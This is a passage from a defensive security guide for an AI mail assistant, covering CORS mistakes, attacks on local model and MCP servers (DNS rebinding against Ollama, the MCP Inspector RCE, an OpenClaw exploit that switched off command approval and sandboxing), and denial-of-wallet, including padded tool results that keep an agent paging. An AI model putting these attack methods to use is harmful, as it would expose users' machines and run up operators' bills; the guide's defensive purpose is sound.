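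CrowdSec first observed attackers exploiting the flaw on 23 January 2026, according to its report *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 21 May and gave federal agencies until 4 June to deal with it. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, issued an alert, *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), on 29 May. Nobody has established how many servers were compromised. CrowdSec points out that the requests came from the victims' home internet addresses, because their browsers sent them. Blocking those addresses would have locked out the victims rather than the attacker.

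A similar refresh cookie did less harm in NocoDB, an open-source database tool. Fluid Attacks' *Insecurely generated cookies In nocodb* reports that the cookie had no SameSite setting and that the refresh endpoint had no other protection against forged requests. A hostile page could trigger a refresh, but it needed a further flaw on NocoDB's own domain to capture the new access token, whereas Langflow's CORS settings let the page read the token directly.

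### Mistakes in matching origins

Copying any request's origin into the response is the worst mistake because it removes the same-origin policy's protection of the API against every website. Developers with many customers or test servers also write their own rules for matching origins, and small errors in these rules can let in untrusted websites.

| Rule | What it lets in |
|---|---|
| Copy the request's origin into the response | Every website |
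| Accept any origin that ends in assistant.example | https://fakeassistant.example, which anyone can register |
| Accept any origin that ends in .assistant.example | The forgotten blog, and any subdomain that an attacker takes over |
| Match a pattern with unescaped dots, such as https://app.assistant.example | https://app-assistant.example, because a dot in a pattern stands for any character |
| Accept null | Any website that puts its script in a sandboxed frame |
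| Rely on the list to keep strangers out of the API | Any program that is not a browser |

FastAPI matches a pattern against the whole origin, but a dot that the developer forgot to escape still matches any character. An exact list of origins avoids this problem. If customers use their own domains, the server can look up each origin in its database and allow only exact matches.

The last row covers two gaps in CORS that later sections discuss. Programs outside a browser can call a product's endpoints directly. Even in a browser, CORS does not apply to WebSockets, and some model servers on users' own machines accept WebSocket connections.

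Of these entries, the assistant's team is most likely to add null. Previews run in a sandboxed frame, so any request they made to the API would have the origin null. A developer who wanted a rent chart to load fresh figures might see the CORS error in the console and add null to the list. But any website can create a sandboxed frame, and requests from that frame would also have the origin null. The page that contains the preview frame should instead fetch the figures and put them into the HTML it sends to the frame.

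## Protecting model servers on a user's own machine

Some people run a language model on their own computer, for privacy or to avoid paying per token. Others run an agent there, or a tool server that lets an assistant read files and start programs. These servers usually listen on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, or localhost, which only programs on the same computer can reach. Because of this, their developers often don't require a login.

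A script on any website can make the user's browser send a request to a model server at 127.0.0.1, and the server receives it as a connection from its own machine. A firewall at the edge of the network doesn't help, because the request never leaves the computer.

Suppose the mail assistant's company offers a desktop helper that runs a small model so users can summarise confidential attachments without uploading them. The assistant's page contacts the helper at http://127.0.0.1:4321. The team has to make the helper accept requests from that page but from no other website.

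### Requests that need no readable reply

If a simple request does the damage on its own, the attacker has no need to read the response, so CORS gives no protection.

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, had a remote code execution (RCE) vulnerability that let a hostile web page run any command on a developer's machine. Inspector has a browser page and a proxy, which listens on the developer's machine and runs a command to start the server under test. Lumelsky (2025) explains in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that the proxy took this command from incoming requests without requiring a login. Many developers had the proxy running without having chosen to, because the command in the official quickstart guide started it automatically.

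Lumelsky's demonstration sent the request to 0.0.0.0 instead of 127.0.0.1. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the machine is on, but a browser request to this address can reach the local machine. Chromium and Firefox still allowed such requests in 2025.

The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity of 9.4 out of 10. GitLab's *MCP Inspector proxy server lacks authentication between the Inspector client and proxy* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of Tenable with finding it. Since version 0.14.1, the proxy has required an access token and checked the Host and Origin request headers.

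The access token is the most important part of that fix. When a page loads an address without asking to read the response, as it does for an image, the browser sends a GET request with no Origin header. A server that rejects only wrong origins will accept that request. Checking the Host header won't block it either, because the header contains the local address the page requested.

### DNS rebinding

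A browser identifies an origin by its host name, not by the numerical address of the machine behind it. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses, and the owner of a domain can change the translation at any time. DNS rebinding exploits this. Suppose a user runs Ollama, a popular program for running language models, which listens on port 11434:

1. The user's browser loads a page from http://letters.example:11434, the hostile site from the previous section. The attacker uses port 11434 because the port is part of the origin.
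2. The attacker changes the DNS record for letters.example so that it points to 127.0.0.1.
3. A script on the page sends a request to its own origin. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ollama on the user's machine.
4. Ollama answers, and the browser lets the script read the response because the origin has not changed.

CORS does not apply, and the script can send any kind of request without a preflight. Doussot (2024) reports in *Technical Advisory* that the switch can take as little as three seconds.

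Doussot, of the security company NCC Group, found that Ollama was open to this attack (CVE-2024-28224). A hostile page could chat with the user's models, delete them or overload the machine. It could also steal files, because Ollama's API let a caller build a model that included a file from the disk, without checking that the file belonged in a model, and then upload that model to a server of the caller's choice. Ollama's developers wrote a fix on the day Doussot reported the flaw, 8 March 2024, and released it six days later in version 0.1.29.

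The attack also works against an automated browser on a server. If the mail assistant's web-fetching tool opened pages in one, a hostile page could try to reach other services on the assistant's machines.

The Host header exposes this attack because it contains the name the browser looked up. In step 3 it is letters.example:11434, which no legitimate request to a local server would contain. Doussot recommends accepting only localhost and the loopback addresses, each with the right port. Serving the local API over https would also help, since the local server has no certificate for letters.example. Some networks filter DNS replies that point to private addresses, but Doussot advises against relying on this as the main defence.

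Several official libraries for building MCP servers lacked this protection or left it off by default. According to the security company Mondoo, the Python library switched it on in version 1.23.0 for servers that listen on the loopback address. Mondoo describes the same weakness and a similar fix in the Go library. The Rust library did not check the Host header until version 1.4.0, which Mondoo dates to 9 April 2026. Developers who built a server with an older version need to update the library and release the server again.

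### WebSockets

A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the page and the server can both send messages at any time. The browser opens it with an ordinary request that includes the page's origin, but it sends no preflight and doesn't check the reply for CORS headers, so only the server can reject a hostile origin. If the server accepts the connection, the page can read everything the server sends.

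OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent mentioned earlier, failed to do this. It can read its owner's messages and run commands on their computer, and a local WebSocket server called the gateway controls it. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes an attack that combined two flaws.

The first flaw was in OpenClaw's control page, which accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it immediately and sent the user's access token. An attacker could therefore steal the token by getting the user to open one link. Most users' gateways listened only on the loopback address, so the attacker could not reach them directly. But the gateway did not check the Origin header, so the attacker's page could open a WebSocket from the victim's browser to the victim's own gateway and log in with the stolen token.

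OpenClaw normally prompts its owner for approval before running a dangerous command, and owners can confine commands to a container. The stolen access token let the attacker change both safeguards through the gateway's API. The attacker's script switched them off and then ran its commands.

GitHub's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) lists version 2026.1.29 as the fix. The control page now prompts the user to confirm a new gateway address. This stops theft of the access token but does not by itself stop other websites from connecting to the gateway.

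A month later, another attack needed no stolen access token. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that if the owner had protected the gateway with a password, a hostile page could guess hundreds of passwords a second, because the gateway's rate limiter ignored local connections. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the page as a trusted device without asking the owner, again because the connection was local. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.25, within a day of the report. Its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional", since the attacker had to guess the password. That is little reassurance for people who chose their own passwords, because Oasis Security estimates that a script could try a list of common passwords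 in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes.

### Which defence stops which attack

| Attack | Secret | Host check | Origin check | Listening only on 127.0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request from a website | Yes | No | Yes for POST; for GET only if the server also refuses requests with no Origin header | No |
| DNS rebinding | Yes | Yes | Same as above | No |
| WebSocket from a website | Yes, if nobody can guess it | No | Yes | No |
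| Program on another computer | Yes | No: it can send any header | No: it can send any header | Yes |

A secret comes first because it is the only defence that works against all four attacks. The program should generate a long, random secret so that the user cannot choose a weak one. The secret should not be in a cookie, because browsers ignore the port when they decide which cookies to send, and every other server on localhost could receive it.

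The Host and Origin checks come next, and they still protect the user if the secret leaks, as it did with OpenClaw. The list of permitted origins should include only those that need the server. Listening only on 127.0.0.1 comes third, because it blocks other computers but not websites open in the user's browser.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, requires servers to validate the Origin header on every connection and respond with status 403 if it is invalid. It only recommends a login and, for local servers, listening on 127.0.0.1. The Origin check is probably the stricter rule because it requires no work from users, whereas a login requires somebody to set up a secret.

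The specification does not require servers to refuse requests without an Origin header, since desktop programs don't usually send one. Browsers always include the header with POST requests but can omit it from GET requests, and the same revision removed the one use of GET. A server that still supports older revisions also needs the Host check or a secret.

A tool server can also avoid the problem by not listening on the network. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that local servers use stdio, in which the assistant starts the server as a program and exchanges text with it directly. A web page cannot join that exchange. Inspector's proxy undermined this protection by accepting web requests and using them to start stdio servers.

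### The checks in the desktop helper

The mail assistant's helper has to listen on the network because a web page uses it. It uses FastAPI, like the main API, and checks each request before doing any work:

```
HOSTS = ["127.0.0.1:4321", "localhost:4321"]
ORIGINS = ["https://app.assistant.example"]

@helper.middleware("http")
async def check_caller(request, call_next):
    sent = request.headers
    if sent.get("host") not in HOSTS:
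        return Response(status_code=403)
    if sent.get("origin") not in ORIGINS:
        return Response(status_code=403)
    if request.method != "OPTIONS":
        key = sent.get("authorization", "").encode()
        if not compare_digest(key, EXPECTED):
            return Response(status_code=401)
    return await call_next(request)
```

EXPECTED holds the secret in the form the page sends it. The helper generates the secret when the user installs the helper, and the user pastes it into the assistant's page once. The check skips OPTIONS requests because a preflight never carries the secret. The helper can refuse requests that have no Origin header because only the assistant's page uses it, and that page's requests are cross-origin, so they always include the header.

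The helper also needs CORS settings like the API's, with the Authorization header allowed and credentials off. The page's CSP needs http://127.0.0.1:4321 in connect-src.

FastAPI runs this kind of middleware only for ordinary HTTP requests, so a WebSocket added later would bypass all three checks without any warning. The developer has to repeat them in the WebSocket's own code, with the Host and Origin checks before it accepts the connection. Scripts cannot add an Authorization header to a WebSocket, so the page has to send the secret in its first message, and the helper should check that message before acting on anything else.

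### Ollama's list of origins

Ollama has no built-in login, as Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* points out, so its users depend on the other defences. By default it listens on 127.0.0.1. Ollama's *FAQ* says the server accepts cross-origin requests from 127.0.0.1 and 0.0.0.0, and that users can permit more origins with the OLLAMA_ORIGINS setting.

ObjectGraph's *Ollama CORS*, which tested version 0.40.3 in October 2026, found that Ollama's actual default list of allowed origins also includes localhost on any port, local files and several kinds of desktop app. Ollama refused preflight requests from any other origin with status 403. A test in the source code of an earlier version checks that the user's origins are added to the defaults, so the setting cannot remove any of them. Any page from another server on the same machine can therefore use the models.

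Many setup guides tell people to set OLLAMA_ORIGINS to a wildcard when a web app fails to connect. This lets every website the user visits send requests to Ollama and read the answers. A user who wants one web app to work should list only that app's origin. Ollama lets users permit browser extensions one at a time or all at once, and they should likewise permit only the ones they need.

Two other common changes weaken the Host check. Ollama checks the header only while it listens on localhost, so setting it to listen on 0.0.0.0 opens it to other computers and removes the main protection against DNS rebinding. Putting Ollama behind a proxy often makes it refuse every request, because the Host header contains the proxy's name. The fix in Ollama's documentation is to have the proxy rewrite the header to localhost:11434. Ollama then receives a local name whatever name the browser requested, so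 the proxy has to check the original name and require a login.

Developers who tighten a server's defaults risk breaking existing installations. Rapid7 describes an MCP server that added a list of permitted hosts in version 0.25.0 to prevent DNS rebinding. By default, however, the server allows every host and every origin. It prints a warning when it starts, but users who don't read it are no safer than before.

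### The browser's permission prompt

Browser makers have begun to address the problem. MDN's *Local network access* explains that the browser classes addresses as public, local (on the user's network) or loopback (on the user's machine). If a public website tries to reach a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user for permission. According to the software maker QZ, Chrome's prompt for loopback addresses describes the request as "Access other apps and services on this device".

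The permission prompt is effective against DNS rebinding because the browser checks the address it is about to connect to, regardless of the domain name. Only sites that use https can ask for permission. Rebinding pages normally use plain http, because the local server couldn't present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, so their requests fail without a prompt.

Chrome 142 introduced the prompt for ordinary requests in October 2025. This first version did not cover WebSockets (Chrome for Developers, 2025), so it would not have stopped the attacks on OpenClaw. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) announced the extension to WebSockets in February 2026, and Chrome 147 added it in April. That spring, the software company Visualware reported that Edge, Brave, Opera and other Chromium-based browsers had the same restrictions, but that Firefox and Safari did not enforce them.

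Even in Chrome, the prompt doesn't name the program that the website wants to reach, and a user who agrees gives the site access to every server on the machine. In *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) concludes that the prompts stop traditional DNS rebinding but protect less well against attackers who coordinate a website with something else they control.

The mail assistant's users will see this prompt when the page first contacts the helper, so the page should explain the reason for it just before it appears. Previews of model-written apps don't share the permission, because an embedded page from another origin gets it only if the main page passes it on through the frame's allow attribute, and the assistant's preview frame lacks that attribute.

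## Setting rate limits by requests, tokens and cost

A logged-in user with a script can pass every check described so far and still cost the mail assistant's company a lot in per-token fees. A hostile email that keeps the model running can do the same. Security researchers use the term "denial of wallet" for an attack that runs up the victim's computing bill instead of taking the service down. Rate limits are the main control against it, but they work only if they measure what the company pays for.

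### Why counting requests is not enough

Suppose the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (invented prices that later examples also use). A question with 500 tokens of input and a 100-token answer costs a fifth of a cent. A request to turn 200,000 tokens of mail into a 20,000-token report costs 60 cents, which is 300 times as much. Under a limit of 20 requests a minute, a user asking short questions can spend 4 cents a minute, while a user requesting reports can spend $12. If the team lowers the limit until the long requests are affordable, people who ask short questions will hit it constantly.

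The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, has changed its advice on rate limits. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommended limiting the number of requests from each source, along with input size checks and timeouts. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry rose from tenth place to sixth and now recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it passes a threshold. The consultancy Citadelo says these breakers should limit recursion depth, loops and fan-out (the number of tasks an agent starts at once).

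A request limit is still useful because each request requires a login check and some database work, even if the model never runs. The limit can be generous if other limits cover the tokens.

### The token bucket

In a token bucket, each caller has a balance of credits, and here each credit allows one token of text. The balance grows by r credits per second up to a capacity of B. In t seconds, a caller can use at most B + rt tokens, which is a full starting balance plus the credits added during that time.

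With a bucket size of B = 100,000 tokens and a refill rate of r = 1,000 tokens per second, a user who has been away long enough for the bucket to fill can use 100,000 tokens at once and then 1,000 per second. The most they can use in an hour is 100,000 + 3,600 × 1,000, or 3.7 million tokens. The server stores each caller's balance and the time of the last update, and calculates the refill when the next request arrives, so it doesn't need a timer.

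The simplest alternative is a fixed window, which counts a caller's usage in each clock minute and then resets to zero. With a limit of 60,000 tokens a minute, a caller can use 60,000 just before the minute ends and 60,000 just after, or 120,000 within a second or two. A sliding window avoids this by counting usage over the last 60 seconds, but the server must then record every recent request or estimate the total from the counts for the current and previous minutes. A token bucket needs only two numbers per caller and lets the developer set the burst size separately from the long-run rate.

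Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for the Claude API and says that a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one request a second. A bucket can have a small capacity even when its refill rate seems sufficient.

A bucket does little to limit the bill over a longer period. The example above allows one user 86.5 million tokens a day, which would cost $173 in input tokens alone. The team also needs a daily budget in money. A fixed window suits that budget because users easily understand an allowance that resets at midnight.

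### Reserving tokens for one call

When a question arrives, the server does not know how long the answer will be. If it charged users only after each answer, someone with a full bucket could start a hundred long answers before paying for the first. The server can prevent this by reserving the most that a call could use:

1. Count the tokens in the whole prompt, including the operator's instructions, the mail and the earlier conversation.
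2. Add the maximum output, which is the cap that the server will send to the provider with the prompt.
3. If the bucket holds enough credits, subtract the total and call the model. If not, refuse with status 429 and give the waiting time in the Retry-After header.
4. When the call ends, read the actual token counts in the provider's response and return the unused credits.

In Python, the core of this is short:

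```
def reserve(bucket, cost, now):
    earned = REFILL * (now - bucket.updated)
    bucket.credits = min(CAPACITY, bucket.credits + earned)
    bucket.updated = now
    if cost > bucket.credits:
        return ceil((cost - bucket.credits) / REFILL)
    bucket.credits -= cost
    return 0

def settle(bucket, reserved, used):
    bucket.credits = min(CAPACITY,
                         bucket.credits + reserved - used)
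```

The first function returns 0 if the call may go ahead, and otherwise the number of seconds to wait. Suppose a user with a full bucket opens three long email threads in separate tabs and asks for a summary of each at the same moment. Each prompt has 30,000 tokens and each answer may have up to 4,000, so each call needs 34,000 credits. The server admits two calls, which leaves 32,000 credits. The third call is 2,000 short, and the server refuses it with a Retry-After of 2. The two summaries are each 500 tokens long, so the server returns 3,500 credits per call.

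Several details can go wrong:

- The check and the subtraction have to happen as one step. Otherwise two requests that arrive together can both see the same balance and both go ahead. A service with several servers has to keep the buckets in a shared store that supports this.
- A call that needs more than B credits can never succeed, however long the user waits. The server should reject it with status 413, "Content Too Large", instead of 429.
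- If the user closes the tab halfway through an answer, the server has to cancel the call to the provider. It then charges for what the model has already read and written.
- If the server crashes during a call, it never returns the unused credits. In a bucket with these settings, the refill makes up for that within 100 seconds. A daily budget does not refill, so its reservations need an expiry time.

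Providers differ in how they apply token limits when the length of the output isn't known in advance. OpenAI counts each request as the larger of the maximum output setting and an estimate based on the prompt's length, and advises developers to set the maximum close to the length they expect. Anthropic estimates the input at the start, corrects the estimate during the request, and counts output only as the model produces it, so a high maximum doesn't use up any of the developer's limit. But a company that pays a provider for output is better off reserving the maximum before each call, because it then knows the most that the call can cost.

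### How OpenAI and Anthropic limit their customers

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who shares a limit | An organisation, and each project within it | An organisation, which can set lower limits for its workspaces |
| Main measures | Requests and tokens, per minute or per day | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute |
| Tiers | Build, Launch and Grow, by total credit purchases | Start, Build and Scale, by usage history and account standing |
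| Monthly spending | An approved limit for each organisation | $500, $1,000 or $200,000, by tier |
| Sudden growth | Refusals even below the other limits | Refusals even below the other limits |

Anthropic's token limits usually matter more than its request limits. In the lowest of these tiers, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. A customer who used all 4,000 requests could average only 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens per request. Input that Anthropic has cached from an earlier request does not count towards the input limit, so a service that repeats long instructions can process several times the stated number of input tokens.

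Neither provider tracks usage separately for each end user of a product like the mail assistant, so a single user can use up the company's whole allowance. OpenAI tells developers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

The monthly caps allow less use than the rate limits do. At the invented price, 2 million input tokens a minute costs $4, so a company in Anthropic's lowest tier could reach its $500 cap in 125 minutes. The API would then refuse its requests until the first of the next month, unless the company got a higher limit. Anthropic reports this with status 429, as it does for an ordinary rate limit, but without a Retry-After header. A server that treats every 429 as temporary would keep retrying for weeks. If a company sets its own lower spending limit, the refusal normally has status 400 instead.

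OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so retrying immediately makes the wait longer. Its official libraries also retry automatically. If the assistant's code makes three attempts and the library makes three for each, one question can produce nine requests. The team should keep one layer of retries, wait at least as long as Retry-After specifies, and add a small random delay so that waiting callers do not all retry at the same time.

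### Agent loops

One question to the mail assistant can lead to many model calls, because each tool result requires another call. A model has no memory between calls, so each prompt has to include the earlier tool results, and the provider charges for them again each time.

Let P be the size of the first prompt and T the size of each tool result. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third reads P + 2T, and so on. Leaving aside the model's own output, N calls read a total of

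NP + TN(N − 1)/2

tokens. With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 4,000 tokens each, the totals are:

| Model calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 |
| 20 | 800,000 |
| 40 | 3,200,000 |

In this example, doubling the number of calls quadruples the tokens. Twenty calls use 800,000 input tokens, although the tools returned less than a tenth of that. A limit on user requests would count all of this as one request.

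A token bucket slows such a loop down if every model call passes through it. Suppose each call takes five seconds and the user starts with the full 100,000 credits. The bucket covers the first eight calls, but the ninth needs 34,000 credits and only 9,000 are left, so the task has to wait 25 seconds. Each later call waits longer. The server should pause the task instead of abandoning it, because the company has already paid for eight calls.

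Caching lowers the cost of repeated input because Anthropic bills tokens from its cache at a fraction of the normal price. The total cost is lower but still grows with the square of the number of calls. Shortening old tool results before the next call reduces both the cost and the amount of input the model has to process.

### Denial of wallet through a tool's results

Loops like this can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause one. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls the results of a tool that an agent already uses. The attacker can't change the user's task or the agent's settings. In one example, a user asks for a breach report, and the document tool returns a padded page with a note that more matches continue on page 2. The agent asks for page 2, and the provider charges for page 1's padding again in that call and every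 later one. The mail assistant's web-fetching tool could retrieve a page like this from any website.

The researchers tested six versions of the attack. Some kept the padding constant or varied its format, one spread it over several tools, and others began with small results and made them larger. One returned little text but asked the model for long analyses. The researchers recorded 243 sessions, including harmless ones for comparison, on six families of models, among them GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3.

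In the worst session, the model processed 14,293 times as many input tokens in total as in its first call. This ratio exaggerates the danger because a very short first prompt inflates it. In five of the six model families, the typical harmless session also had a ratio between 24 and 55. Cost is a better guide. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless one, which cost 2.5 cents. Of the 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than 10 cents.

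Most of that cost came from making the agent run for a long time. When Zhang and colleagues compared four-round attacks with harmless four-round tasks, constant padding raised the cost by only 25 to 31 percent.

They then tested four limits that the agent's own software applies before each new model call. The middle of their three settings was:

| What the limit covers | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Size of the prompt | 20,000 tokens in one call, 50,000 in a session |
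| Growth of the prompt since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth is also above 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | 5 rounds in a row, 3 calls in one round, 15 calls in total |
| Spending | 10 cents in a session |

All three settings stopped all 41 recorded attacks. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences, most designed to stay below the growth limit. The middle setting stopped these too, at a cost of at most 10.5 cents. Of 25 live attack sessions, the limits blocked 23 before the next model call, and the provider's cap on request size blocked the other two.

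The growth limit usually triggered first, and it stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. The same threshold would not work for the mail assistant, because a single 30,000-token email thread would exceed it on the first search. The team has to measure how fast prompts grow in ordinary use and set the limit above that rate.

The study also compared ways for the agent to handle old tool results. In tasks where later results repeated the earlier facts, keeping old results in full cost 21 to 36 percent more on average than deleting or shortening them. When a task depended on earlier results, deleting them left the agent with only 2 successes in 12 with each of two providers. Replacing them with short summaries gave 10 and 11 successes in 12, and ordinary code wrote the summaries without another model call. Summaries are the better choice where the software can tell which facts matter, which is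 easier for a database record than for a letter from a landlord.

Zhang and colleagues audited the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and the software that connects them. Seventeen had at least one of the four kinds of limit. One of these limited cost, and none had all four. These numbers are weak evidence of how well assistants protect themselves, because an MCP server provides tools and usually does not decide what goes back into the model's prompt. When contacted, the maintainers of MCP's Python library told the researchers that the application calling the tools is responsible for limiting what the model reads again. Developers can conclude from the audit that a tool server rarely comes with any of these limits.

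### Very long answers and full memory

An attacker can also make a single call use more computing power by getting the model to write for a very long time. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the search for prompts that do this. The search uses only the text and length of each reply, so it also works against commercial models whose internals are secret. To measure the harm to other users, the researchers attacked their own server, which ran the model on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). Five requests a minute were enough to make responses take up to 100 times as long and to cut the server's throughput to as little as 1 percent of its normal level. A limit of ten requests a minute, which the researchers describe as typical, would not have blocked this attack.

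A cap on output length sets a known maximum cost for each such prompt. For models that reason before answering, the cap has to include the reasoning, since the provider charges for that too.

Wang, Fan and colleagues found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) that long answers alone do little harm to other users. They ran a model on one GPU with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and made half to three quarters of the requests hostile ones that produced very long outputs. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for the first word of an answer. The delay was small because vLLM admits a new request as soon as any running one finishes, so short requests keep passing through the places on the server that long answers don't occupy.

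GPU memory is the weak point, because the server uses it to store intermediate results for every token of each running request's prompt and answer. When the memory is full, new requests have to queue, and the server may push out a running request and redo its work later. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that fills the memory and keeps it full. It increased the wait for the first word of other users' answers by up to 742 times and cost 30 to 40 percent less than earlier attacks. Li and colleagues also reported that their prompts saturated the GPU memory, so the two studies probably describe the same failure.

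A token bucket limits how fast callers use tokens, but this attack depends on how many tokens the model server holds at one moment. A company that runs its own model should therefore also cap the total of all open reservations and each caller's share of it. The reservation procedure already supplies this total, since it adds the input and maximum output for each running call. The mail assistant rents its model, so the provider has to deal with full memory. The assistant's users would notice slow answers, or the assistant's own server would receive status 503, which OpenAI uses for an overloaded model.

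### The limits for assistant.example

The team sets limits at three levels, and every model call has to satisfy all of them:

| | One user | One customer organisation | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket capacity (tokens) | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Refill (tokens per second) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Questions running at once | 3 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Spending per day | $5 | $250 | $5,000 |

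Each question is also limited to 12 model calls, 300,000 tokens in total, and 4,000 output tokens per call. In the agent loop described earlier, 12 calls use 288,000 input tokens, which leaves 12,000 for output. The most expensive question costs just under a dollar, so $5 covers at least five of those. A more ordinary question, with five calls and about 1,000 tokens of output, costs 11 cents, so a user can ask about 45 a day.

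The team based the limits for the whole service on the provider's limits. The service can use at most 8 million tokens a minute, while Anthropic's highest standard tier allows 10 million input tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves some room for bursts. Spending $5,000 every day would total $155,000 in a 31-day month, below that tier's cap of $200,000. The limits for organisations and the whole service also cap the total use of callers who spread their requests over many accounts.

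The server makes the reservations at all three levels or at none. If the organisation's bucket is empty, for example, the server returns the user's credits before refusing the request. It reserves money the same way, based on the price of the maximum output.

These checks belong in the one function that calls the provider. Checks at the API's entrance would count questions but miss retries, scheduled jobs and the later calls in a loop. Microsoft compares five ready-made tools and notes that LiteLLM, a gateway that passes calls on to many providers, can cap a loop of calls through a team's budget if they all use the same team key. Langfuse, another of the five, cannot stop calls at all.

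If the server refuses a request before it starts answering, it returns an ordinary 429 response. Once an answer has begun to stream, the server has already sent status 200 and cannot change it, so it has to report the limit as a message in the stream. The page has to display that message as a service error, not as part of the model's answer.

### What tight limits cost

Low limits also stop legitimate work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the cap of five consecutive tool rounds interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps. They then applied the cap only when the prompt was also growing. The new rule interrupted none of those workflows and still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

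The spending cap caused a more expensive kind of failure, in which the operator paid for most of the work but the user got no result. With a fixed budget of 10 cents, 9 of 24 tasks stopped early, each after completing nine of its ten steps. A second version raised the budget to as much as 16 cents when the software could verify progress, and it completed 22 tasks instead of 13. The researchers note that the larger budget alone may explain the improvement. The tight cap reduced the average cost of a session only from 11.3 cents to 9.9 cents, and it raised the cost of each completed task from about 12 cents to about 18 cents.

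The mail assistant therefore reserves part of each question's allowance for a final call. When a question has used 11 calls or nearly 300,000 tokens, the server makes that call without tools, prompting the model to answer from what it has found so far and list what it did not check. The user gets a partial answer and can decide whether to continue.

An attacker can also use a limit to lock out the user it is supposed to protect. If a hostile email sends the assistant into a long loop every time it appears in a search, five questions could use up the user's $5 daily budget, and the assistant would stop working until midnight. Without a daily budget, the company would pay more, but the assistant would still work. Limits on each question keep one loop from using the whole day's budget. When a question hits its limit, the server can show which messages and web pages used the most tokens and offer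 to repeat the question without them. Users should always be able to read and send mail, even after the assistant's budget runs out.

The same thing can happen to a whole organisation if a few accounts spend its $250 daily budget, and to every customer if someone exhausts the $5,000 daily budget for the service. A hard stop at $5,000 limits the bill from a denial-of-wallet attack but causes an outage. The team sets an alert at half of each daily budget so that a person can block the accounts responsible or raise the limit before the assistant stops answering everyone else.

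## Misuse that rate limits slow down or miss

A rate limit applies to an identity, which may be an account, an API key or a network address. The limit's strength therefore depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity.

Suppose the company offers a free two-week trial to anyone with an email address. At the assistant's limit of $5 per user per day, each trial account could use up to $70 of computing, and somebody who signed up a thousand times could exhaust the service's $5,000 budget every day. An account is worth its daily allowance times the number of days it lasts, and the abuse pays as long as a new account costs less than that. The company can shrink the allowance, close bad accounts sooner or make new ones harder to get. Shrinking the allowance is easiest, but it affects honest users most because they have only one account each.

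### Training rival models through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. AI companies distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

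That average covers large differences between the companies. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek about 150,000. Moonshot made over 3.4 million through what Anthropic calls hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to its post, the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts, spread over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

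In a June letter to two US senators, reported by Euronext, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of making more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. The mail assistant's daily budget allows about 45 ordinary questions per user, so the average account could have stayed within it.

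Individual prompts may not look suspicious either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any customer might send. It became evidence of misuse only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. A server that counts each account's requests separately misses these patterns because it does not compare accounts.

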